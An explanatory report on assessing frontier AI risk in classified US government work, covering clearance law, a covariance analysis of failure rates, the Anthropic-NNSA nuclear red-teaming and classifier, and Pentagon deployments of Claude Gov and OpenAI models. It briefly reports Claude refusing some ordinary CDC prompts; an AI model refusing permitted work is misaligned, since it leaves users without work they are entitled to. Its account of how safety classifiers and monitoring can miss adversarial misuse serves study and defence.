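# Joint classified risk assessment of frontier AI: institutional designs and the record of cleared review bodies

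## What developers know, what governments know, and how the two combine

A joint classified risk assessment of frontier AI is an estimate of the harm that an AI model could do in secret government work. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The assessment combines knowledge that the developer and the deploying agency normally hold separately. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), test results and incident records. The deploying agency is the military, intelligence or other government body that uses the model.

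Developers know about failure modes, which are the specific ways a model goes wrong and the conditions that cause them. For example, a model might translate news reports well but lose the word "not" when translating radio speech that is slangy and noisy. The harm an error does in a particular mission is its operational consequence. Losing a "not" would require a correction in a digest of foreign newspapers, but could lead to deaths in a warning of an attack. The operational consequence often depends on facts that the agency is not allowed to tell outsiders.

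The US government wants these models quickly. In June 2026 President Trump signed the current policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and also to assure that the models are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard methods of testing. It also foresees joint red-team exercises with willing companies, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Nothing in the public text obliges a developer to hand over its failure records, or an agency to tell a developer what a failure would cost. (The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may or may not go further.)

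### Clearance, need-to-know and Restricted Data

Most American secrecy rests on presidential orders rather than statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) lists such orders back to March 1940, and some lawyers read the case law as giving the President complete authority over classified information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, governs access. The text published by the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that supervises the system, sets three conditions for seeing classified information: an agency head or delegate must have found the person eligible, which is what people ordinarily mean by a clearance; the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement; and the person must have a need to know the information.

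Clearances match the three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, but because of the last condition, need-to-know, a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read any particular Top Secret file. Someone in government must also agree that the holder needs that file. The order lets agencies waive need-to-know for historians, former senior appointees, and former presidents and vice presidents, but not for technical reviewers. An outside expert on AI failures, even a cleared one, therefore depends on an agency's judgement that the expert needs to know about the mission.

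Other restrictions can apply on top of these. The agency that originates a document can mark it to bar recipients from passing it to another agency without permission. A few senior officials can also create special access programmes for information under exceptional threat, and must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Even for the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the government's secrecy system, an agency head may limit access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone in extremely sensitive cases. A panel of a dozen AI specialists is therefore unlikely to gain access easily.

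Nuclear weapons information is governed by its own law, the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) lists the three subjects the category covers: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (in practice, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb); and the use of that material to produce energy. The Act gave authority over Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Commission alone, and that authority has since passed to the Department of Energy.

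That arrangement soon caused problems. The 1946 Act did not separate information about how a weapon works from information about how soldiers store it and plan to use it, so everyone who handled weapons needed the energy agency's own "Q" clearance, and the armed forces rotated people faster than they could be vetted. Congress responded in 1954 by adding a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. It deals mainly with the military use of weapons, and the energy and defence departments control it jointly. Congress thus had to rewrite the law within a decade because rules made for weapons designers did not fit the work of the armed forces.

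Ordinary classified information is declassified on a set date or event unless someone exempts it, but Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, and only Department of Energy reviewers can declassify a document that contains it. Its definition also covers "all data" on the listed subjects except what the government has released. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* explains that many have read this to mean that such information is "born classified", even if no government agency created it. On that reading, a company that probes its own model for weapon designs could produce legally secret material on its own computers. The Department of Energy issues permits that let private parties see some Restricted Data, but its *10 CFR 725.6* (1976) excludes Top Secret information and anything on the design, manufacture or use of weapons.

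Some classified information does not need to be secret. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* called overclassification "rampant" and linked it to a broken declassification system. If that is right, agencies could tell developers more about the consequences of failures without harming security. But an engineer without a clearance cannot tell which information is needlessly classified, and an official who wrongly guesses that something is safe to share faces criminal, civil or administrative sanctions.

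### Who holds what

Before release, a developer tests its model, including by red teaming, and keeps the results, even unfavorable ones. It knows which weaknesses it tried to train away and which came back. After release, it collects reports of problems from a very large number of users, so it can detect a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand conversations, which a single customer could not distinguish from a chance error. It also knows how it intended the model to behave. Without that information, an outsider may be unable to tell a defect from a design choice.

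The agency has the other half of the information needed to assess risk. It knows its missions and what share of the model's work each one takes. It has the model's inputs, which are intercepted messages, sensor readings, informants' reports, and years of files in formats that nobody else uses. It has studied its adversaries and has some idea which of them would try to feed the model false material. It also knows what it could lose if the model gives a bad answer and what could prevent that loss, such as an analyst who checks each output before anyone acts on it. A developer sees almost none of this. Anthropic has stated that it cannot see at all how its models are used on classified networks.

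The law bars agencies from sharing some of what they know, while developers withhold information mostly out of self-interest. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, favours much more sharing between government and AI companies, but concedes that some intelligence is too sensitive to pass on because it could reveal sources or methods. It also says that private companies hold critical information about frontier models, and that they may resist disclosing advanced capabilities to protect their competitive position and may hesitate to report incidents for fear of harming their reputation. Developers also have a legitimate reason for reticence, since a precise list of the conditions under which a model fails would show others how to make it fail.

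This difference makes it much easier for information to flow from developers to agencies than back. A chief executive can decide to give an agency the company's incident log and risk only commercial harm, while an intelligence officer is not free to share the agency's information with the company. The obstacle for developers is that they have few reasons to share.

NSPM-11 gives developers a new reason to tell the government about flaws, but it may also discourage them from doing so. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can change the model for ordinary customers without first explaining why. For a national security customer, it must get approval before making a material change, and a sensible official will want to know what the flaw is.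 However, the White House also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, which include reliability. A supplier might reasonably worry that a long and candid list of failures would count against it.

Earlier policy had divided the work explicitly. In October 2024 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which Trump's memorandum later rescinded. NSM-25 recognised that much of the relevant expertise was in the private sector, and it made the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. But the institute's duties did not extend to evaluating systems for the government's own national security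 use, which was left to the agencies considering that use. The institute therefore had no mandate to assess how failures would affect a mission, although it was the body closest to the developers' knowledge of those failures.

NSM-25 ordered classified tests on cyber, nuclear and radiological risks, and a plan for similar tests on chemical and biological risks. The tests were meant to measure how much a model could help someone, such as a hacker or bomb-maker, cause harm deliberately. A model can pass all of them and still be a poor choice for an intelligence agency if, for example, it misreads one in five damaged documents.

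### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

To see what the separation costs, one needs a definition of risk with room for both kinds of knowledge. The standard one came out of the nuclear power industry's arguments over safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each answer is a line in a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

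R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Analysts still work this way. Paté-Cornell (2025), writing for the Hoover Institution, cites the same paper for the rule that quantifying risk requires computing the probability and consequences of each failure scenario.

A developer can fill in the table's scenarios and some of the probabilities but not the damage, while an agency can fill in the scenarios and damage but not the probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick call a list of scenarios and damages without likelihoods a hazard, meaning a source of danger, and not yet a risk. The ocean, for example, is a hazard to everyone, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in a liner. An agency that knows only how bad a failure would be can't tell how great a risk it takes by using the system it has bought.

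The scenario columns will not match either, because a developer describes a scenario by the model's behaviour ("invents a citation when the source text is truncated") and an agency describes it by the mission ("analyst reports a meeting that never took place"). Someone who has seen both lists has to work out that these are the same event.

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that risk is relative to the observer. They give the example of a Los Angeles man in whose mailbox some people had put a rattlesnake. The man would have said that reaching in for the post was not risky, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed, yet neither would have been reasoning badly. On this view a probability measures a state of knowledge, so two people with different knowledge will properly assign different numbers. A developer and an agency can therefore each produce a competent assessment of the same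 model in the same use, reach opposite conclusions, and both be right given what they know. They will close that gap by sharing what they know, not by being more rigorous separately. The paper adds that awareness is itself a safeguard, since a driver who knows of a hole around the corner runs less risk from it.

People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading because multiplication makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance. They preferred "probability *and* consequence", and wanted the full curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage, for every level. Their objection applies even when one person knows all the numbers. When the numbers come from two parties who do not talk to each other, multiplication can introduce a second, far larger error.

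### The missing covariance

Suppose the developer reports the model's average failure rate and the agency reports the average loss if the model fails. Multiplying the two gives the correct expected loss per task only in special cases.

Pick one task at random from everything the agency gives the model. Let *f* be the failure rate in the use to which that task belongs, and *c* the loss if the model fails there. Both vary from use to use. The expected loss is the average of the product, E[fc], where E stands for the average over all tasks. The covariance of *f* and *c* measures whether they run high together:

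Cov(f,c) = E[(f − E[f])(c − E[c])]

Multiply out the brackets and take averages. The two cross terms each come to −E[f]E[c], the last term to +E[f]E[c], and what remains is E[fc] − E[f]E[c]. Rearranged:

E[fc] = E[f]E[c] + Cov(f,c)

The first term on the right is the product of the two parties' averages, and the second is the covariance, which that product leaves out. Neither party can calculate the covariance alone, because it depends on which failure rate goes with which loss. The product is correct only if the covariance is zero, which happens when the model fails equally often in every use, when every failure causes the same loss, or when failure rate and loss have no linear relation.

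In a hypothetical example, an agency is offered two models, X and Y. It has routine work, serious work and a small amount of critical work for a model to do.

| Use | Share of tasks | Loss if model fails | X's failure rate | Y's failure rate | Contribution to expected loss, X | Contribution to expected loss, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1 | 1% | 3% | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Serious | 9% | 10 | 2% | 3% | 0.018 | 0.027 |
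| Critical | 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 2.000 | 0.100 |
| All tasks | 100% | 11.8 (average) | 1.28% (average) | 2.98% (average) | 2.027 (total) | 0.154 (total) |

X's developer reports an average failure rate of 1.28%, and the agency reports an average loss of 11.8. Multiplying the two gives 0.151, but the true expected loss is 2.027, more than thirteen times as much. The difference, 1.876, is the covariance between failure rate and loss. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 1% of tasks on which X fails most.

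Y fails in 2.98% of tasks, more than twice as often as X, but it fails least often on the tasks where failure causes the largest losses. Its covariance is therefore negative, at −0.198, and its true expected loss is only 0.154. The product of the averages is 0.352, so separate assessment overstates the risk by a factor of 2.3. An agency that relied on the products of the averages would buy X and reject Y, and its expected loss would be thirteen times what it would be with Y.

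The average failure rate does not narrow down the expected loss much either. Suppose the agency has the same three uses for a model and knows only its published failure rate, 1.28% of tasks. The expected loss is 0.013 if every failure falls in routine work, and about 10, almost 800 times as much, if as many failures as possible fall in critical work.

Kaplan and Garrick's curves show the same comparison without reducing it to an average. In a million tasks, X fails 12,800 times and Y fails 29,800 times, so Y is worse for anyone concerned about failures of any size. But 2,000 of X's failures cause losses of 1,000 units each, compared with 100 of Y's. The curves therefore cross, and which model is riskier depends on the size of loss being considered.

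If an agency records the loss from each failure, its average will include the covariance, but only for the model it used. An agency that had used Y would find an average loss of 5.2 units per failure. If it then switched to X and applied this figure to X's lower failure rate, it would predict an expected loss of 0.066, about a thirtieth of the true value. Agencies do switch models. In September 2026, Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon was fast-tracking such a migration. After the move, what its users had learned about losses from Anthropic's errors would be a doubtful guide to losses from another company's.

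Risk analysts have argued over this elementary formula before. After the attacks of 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security set priorities with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008) objected that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among its parts, and Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, added that omitting these correlations can reverse the ranking of risks, as it does for X and Y. Their opponents complained that toy examples prove nothing about real assessments. Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is logically correct, but it doesn't establish how large the error is in practice. Nor do the numbers for X and Y, which show only that separate assessment can fail badly.

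The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. Its committee found that dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence was a sound way to think about it, and that multiplying the three was well established for floods and earthquakes, where analysts can check the results against long records. The committee judged multiplication inadequate for terrorism because the three factors are not independent there. It said the method would work if analysts estimated conditional distributions, meaning the likelihood of each factor given the others. For AI, that means estimating a failure rate for each use instead of one rate for all uses.

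There are decent reasons to expect either a positive or a negative covariance in real classified work. Critical missions tend to involve unusual inputs, long chains of reasoning and people trying to deceive the model, all of which should make failures more common where they do the most harm. But developers may train hardest on the tasks that look dangerous, and operators may prepare their inputs more carefully when lives are at stake. The data that could settle the question are split between company servers and classified networks.

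A joint assessment prevents a disaster when the covariance is positive and stops an agency from rejecting a useful model when it is negative. It can also reveal options that neither party would see alone. In the example, the best policy is to use X for routine and serious work and Y for critical work, which reduces the expected loss to 0.127, lower than using either model for all the work.

### Failures the developer has never seen

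The example so far assumes that somebody knows the failure rate in each use. If the developer has tested the right types of task, it can give the agency a table of failure rates by type. The agency can then add its shares and losses privately, without revealing any secrets to the company. This would be a large improvement on a single average.

The developer has never seen the inputs that produce X's 20% failure rate. It tests on public documents, on material it has bought or written, and on whatever its customers let it see. Suppose none of this resembles the agency's critical work, so the developer assumes that X will fail there 2% of the time, as it does in serious work. The calculation then gives an expected loss of 0.227, which is too low by a factor of nine even though every step is correct.

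The same gap appears in NSPM-11's definitions. It defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A developer can measure reliability under conditions it knows, but only a test on the agency's material, or on a faithful imitation of it, can show whether the model is robust in a setting the developer may not know about. Changes to the model widen the gap. A model given further training for military work may not fail in the same places as the public version, and according to Vincent, officials described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models.

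If the agency did the testing alone, it would have the inputs but would not know where to look. If it draws 1,000 tasks at random from its ordinary workload, about ten will be critical, and there is a 13% chance that the sample will contain no critical failure by X. In that case, the agency would conclude that X is excellent. A developer's engineer who knew that the model struggles with overlapping speakers, for example, could tell the testers to collect fifty such recordings, and they would find the flaw within the hour. This is the strongest case for combining the two kinds of knowledge during testing rather than exchanging finished tables, though using a cleared engineer is only one of several ways to do so.

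Some possible failures will not be on anyone's list. Critics of the first big reactor safety study said they worried less about the accidents it covered than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Part of that evidence is always that nothing in the category has happened yet, because anything that had would be listed separately. This evidence is weaker than it looks for a frontier model. A developer may have seen hundreds of millions of conversations without a particular failure, but if the failure needs a type of input that exists only on classified networks, those conversations provide almost no evidence about it. The "other" category for classified work should therefore carry more probability than the developer's long public experience suggests, and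 the developer and the government need to judge together how much more.

Adversaries make all these numbers unstable. Brown and Cox pointed out that analysts cannot account for what an attacker knows if the attacker knows more than they do, and that an estimate can become wrong when the attacker learns of it and strikes elsewhere. The National Research Council also thought that no simple product could represent this kind of feedback, even with conditional probabilities. For an AI model, this means that an adversary partly controls *f*. An opponent who discovers that X misreads a certain type of document will produce more of them and save them for the occasions when a mistake harms the agency most. This raises the covariance, so last year's joint table gives too low a figure, however carefully the two parties filled it in.

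## Testing Claude for nuclear risks with the US nuclear weapons agency

In early 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not find out alone, because the people who know which facts would be most useful to a bomb-maker work for the government and are not allowed to tell the company. The NNSA had those people, but it needed a copy of the model somewhere they could safely type what they knew.

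Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency examined the risk that a member of the public could get Claude's help with a nuclear bomb. This differs from the risk of a model failing while an intelligence agency relies on it. Still, the two organizations had to combine knowledge that neither could hand over in full, and Anthropic has described how they did it.

### From a Top Secret cloud to a classifier

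The NNSA started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which broke the story that November. Anthropic has since dated the formal partnership to February. The agency's staff red teamed the model in a Top Secret computing environment, for which Anthropic drew on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. The testers later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

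The secure environment mattered because a question can reveal a secret as easily as an answer can. A weapons specialist who asks about a particular step in a design reveals that the step is important, and on the public version of Claude that question would have gone to a private company's servers. It is less clear whether the testers could enter Restricted Data, the legally separate category covering weapon design. NNSA (2026) did not announce the first cloud with enterprise-wide authorisation to process Restricted Data at the Secret level until June 2026. Even if testers had to keep such data out of their prompts, they could still use what they knew to judge Claude's replies.

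Anthropic does not run its own tests of Claude for nuclear risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model, states that the company relies on the NNSA for this. Any developer has a legal reason for caution, since weapon designs may be "born classified".

After a year of red teaming, the two organisations began to build a defence, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. They turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories.

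Anthropic and the NNSA then tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, because Anthropic would not give the government its users' conversations and the NNSA would not give Anthropic classified examples. The NNSA provided some example prompts that it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 synthetic prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

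By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic.

### What each side kept back

| Direction | What crossed | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to NNSA | Claude models for the secure environment; synthetic prompts and the classifier's scores for them | Users' conversations |
| NNSA to Anthropic | High-level metrics and guidance; the list of indicators; example prompts; verdicts on the labels | Classified weapons information; detailed test findings |

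The list of indicators made the exchange possible. It let Anthropic build a working tool without learning how to make a bomb, because the NNSA could describe what a suspicious question looks like without answering it or explaining why it is dangerous.

One drawback of this approach is that some indicators may themselves be too secret to share, because naming them would reveal the step in a design that matters most. If the NNSA left those out, the classifier will tend to miss the conversations that could do the most harm. Anthropic cannot check for this gap without knowing the omitted indicators. The NNSA could check by running the finished classifier on classified prompts inside its own secure environment, but Anthropic's description of the project mentions only synthetic prompts.

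The NNSA knows what a weapons programme needs, but it has not seen what millions of people ask Claude, so it could not tell Anthropic which innocent conversations would look suspicious.

A short list could be so effective because the problem was misuse. The facts that would help a bomb-maker change slowly, and they are dangerous whoever asks for them. An agency that uses a model in its own nuclear work has to worry about much more, including how the model behaves when sensors disagree or officers have only minutes to decide. A list of warning signs for these problems would have to describe the sensors and procedures, which are secret.

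In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Its account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), records a repeated complaint that policymakers often do not understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers often do not understand nuclear operations or crisis decisions well enough to foresee how their systems might behave. The Federation suggested a purpose-built testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems, covering adversarial failures and how well people and models work together. The NNSA's work with Anthropic did not have to deal with any of these issues.

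### How much the test figures show

Anthropic published three results from the synthetic test. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, it raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. About one harmful prompt in nineteen therefore got through. (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported this error the wrong way round, as harmless conversations flagged as harmful, and then corrected it.)

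The three percentages are enough to work out the mix of prompts. Let *h* be the share that were harmful. The classifier got 94.8% of those right and all of the rest, so:

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

This gives *h* = 0.038/0.052, or about 73%. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign. These counts are inferences from rounded percentages, not published numbers. (A set of 312 prompts, with 231 harmful, 12 of those missed, and 81 benign, would reproduce all three percentages.)

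The overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples, so it is not very informative. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% on a set that was half harmful. A useless classifier that labelled everything harmful would have scored about 73% on Anthropic's set.

The absence of false alarms sounds more impressive, but 81 prompts are too few to support much. Suppose the classifier's true false-positive rate is *q*, meaning that it wrongly flags a share *q* of benign conversations. The chance that it makes no mistake in 81 independent tries is (1 − q)⁸¹. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

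q = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of error-free tries, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the false-positive rate. So the test is consistent with a perfect classifier, and also with one that wrongly flags about one benign conversation in 27.

The difference between a false-positive rate of zero and one of 3.7% matters a lot in real traffic, because almost all conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose there were a million benign conversations and 100 harmful ones. A classifier that caught about 95 of the harmful ones and had no false positives would flag only those 95. With a false-positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag 37,000 benign conversations, so only about one flag in 390 would be correct. To show that the false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, Anthropic would need to test roughly 30,000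 benign prompts without a single false positive.

The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. According to the same announcement, the classifier made mistakes in ordinary conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. It did not publish the number of mistakes.

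The second step reasonably addresses part of the problem. Many false alarms are acceptable in a first filter if a later one can clear them with little effort. But the second step reviews only the conversations that the classifier flags, so it cannot catch a harmful one that the classifier missed.

The detection rate is statistically more certain, because most of the prompts were harmful. If the inferred counts are about right, the 95% range for the share of harmful prompts missed runs from about 3% to 9%. It is less clear how well the prompts represent real misuse. Anthropic described the synthetic data as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and found real traffic more complicated. Someone serious about building a weapon would try to look like an engineering student, or spread the questions over many accounts. Anthropic also did not state whether it calculated the final figures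 on prompts it had kept out of the cycle of adjustment and retesting. If it reused prompts, the figures overstate the classifier's accuracy.

In live use, the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's own red teamers sent Claude as part of their routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. This encouraging result shows that it works outside the laboratory on people who are not trying to avoid it. It doesn't show how often the classifier misses, because a missed conversation looks like any other unflagged conversation.

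A more basic doubt is whether the year of red teaming tested Claude's safeguards. Claude learned mainly from public text, which should not contain weapon secrets. If the NNSA's testers got little dangerous help from it, that may have been because it knew little, in which case the tests would provide almost no evidence about whether its safeguards work. Anthropic argues that the work is still needed because developers must keep checking whether increasingly capable models provide dangerous technical knowledge. That seems right to the extent that a capable model could work out, or piece together from public sources, things that nobody wrote down for it. But this argument supports repeating the tests on each new model, and a good result for Claude 3 Sonnet is weak evidence about its successors.

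Anthropic does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations. The system card for Opus 4.6 reports each biological test with scores and thresholds that a biologist could dispute, but its entry on nuclear and radiological risk is a single paragraph about the partnership. Even Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy, who together decide what safeguards a model needs, have only the NNSA's high-level metrics and guidance to base that decision on.

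### After the February 2026 order

In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months. A week later Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

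It is not publicly known whether the nuclear testing continued after that review. The order was about using Anthropic's products, and testing a model to protect the public is different from relying on it to write reports. The department could have made that distinction, but its statement about "all" contracts and uses does not suggest that it did.

Later evidence is mixed. An official said in June that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government computer systems during a testing exercise, according to WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If that exercise came after the order, at least one part of the government was still willing to test the company's models, though for computer security rather than nuclear risk. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,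 published in September, has headings for chemical and biological weapons and none for nuclear ones, which may reflect a change in how the company organises its reports. An undated Anthropic page about its work with the Energy Department lists the classifier among "past projects", but that could simply mean the partners had finished building it.

Anthropic built the classifier and runs it on its own traffic, so it does not need the government's permission to operate it. If the partnership ended, Anthropic would lose the NNSA's testing of new models and revisions to the list of indicators, but the classifier would still work on the dangers the NNSA had identified by 2025.

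Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the approach, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. The company planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of the threats, tests and safeguards, but the Forum releases related material only after expert review, since publication could help an attacker. Its description of the project names no other developer whose models the NNSA tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release, but the institute lacked the NNSA's knowledge of weapons. Other developers may have unannounced arrangements with the NNSA; Anthropic's own went unreported for about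 seven months.

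## AI models on US military classified networks

While the NNSA was testing Claude, defence and intelligence agencies were using it for their own classified work. They began in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses.

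In February 2026, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. As written, the agreement keeps OpenAI in much closer contact with its models than Anthropic was with its own, so OpenAI could contribute more information to a joint assessment about how its models fail.

### What Anthropic can see

Once the Pentagon deploys a Claude model on a classified network, Anthropic cannot access the model, run monitoring tools, see how the Pentagon uses it, change it or shut it down, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April. The Pentagon can give cleared Anthropic engineers access, but they then work for the Pentagon's purposes and under its supervision.

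In a parallel case in California, the government ultimately did not dispute that Anthropic lacks this access. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon checks a model. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so any correction requires training a replacement. Before each replacement is used in operations, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

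Anthropic could tell the testers where to look for a model's weaknesses before deployment, but afterwards it can add only what it works out from the Pentagon's feedback.

That feedback seems to have contained little about failures. Anthropic stated in the California case that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Claude may have worked well, but people who use a model for two years will see it make mistakes, and users on classified networks may have had no easy way to describe them to the company. The one problem that the government's lawyers kept raising came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic heard about the refusals and worked with the government to fix them.

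Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, and a joint assessment could use these scores. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The Pentagon could share totals without sharing prompts, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic high-level metrics. However, the scores presumably measure how worrying a request is, not whether Claude answered it correctly, so assessors would learn more about misuse than about errors.

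Anthropic offered the Pentagon its knowledge of how Claude fails. In a January 2026 email, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and deferred to the Pentagon on how to conduct operations. A joint assessment would divide the work similarly, but Amodei was using this division to argue for contractual limits, which the Pentagon rejected.

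### What OpenAI's agreement adds

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the public terms of the other arrangement. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI operates the "safety stack" (the classifiers and other safeguards around the model) and keeps full discretion over it. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers study whether AI systems do what people intend.) The company set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

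| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring during use | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Developer's control after deployment | None | Full discretion over the safety stack |
| Developer's cleared staff | Access only if the Pentagon grants it | Engineers on site, researchers "in the loop" |
| What the developer could bring to a joint assessment | Known weaknesses and test results | The same, and possibly failures seen in live use |

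A cleared researcher who saw a model make an error in classified work could recognise it as one the company had already seen in public use. The researcher could then try variations to find out what triggers the error and estimate how often it will recur.

It is unclear whether any OpenAI researcher could do this. "In the loop" could mean reading live conversations, reviewing selected incidents, or being available if an engineer calls. OpenAI has not said how many researchers it means, what they may read, or whether they may share lessons, with classified details removed, with the uncleared colleagues who train the next model. Their clearances do not settle what they may read or share, because need-to-know still applies.

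The classifiers may not help much with ordinary errors. OpenAI presents them as a way to verify that nobody crosses its red lines, and a classifier that detects domestic surveillance would not flag a mistranslated word. Even a complete record of prompts and answers would not show what an officer did with an answer, so OpenAI would not know the operational consequence unless the Pentagon described it. The contract language that OpenAI published does not require either party to report failures to the other.

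The agreement also excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which OpenAI said in a 2 March update would not use its services without a new agreement. In the same update, OpenAI described a planned working group of AI developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. These would be the right people to compare failures with their consequences, but OpenAI described the group's subjects only as emerging capabilities, privacy and national security challenges.

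Even if OpenAI's researchers see everything, they will be judging their employer's product, so someone else would need to check their conclusions. They could still supply a joint assessment with evidence that nobody else has.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, and in February 2026 it refused to lift them when given a final deadline.

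President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. The NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders, which may have covered the nuclear testing. Judge Lin suspended some of these measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

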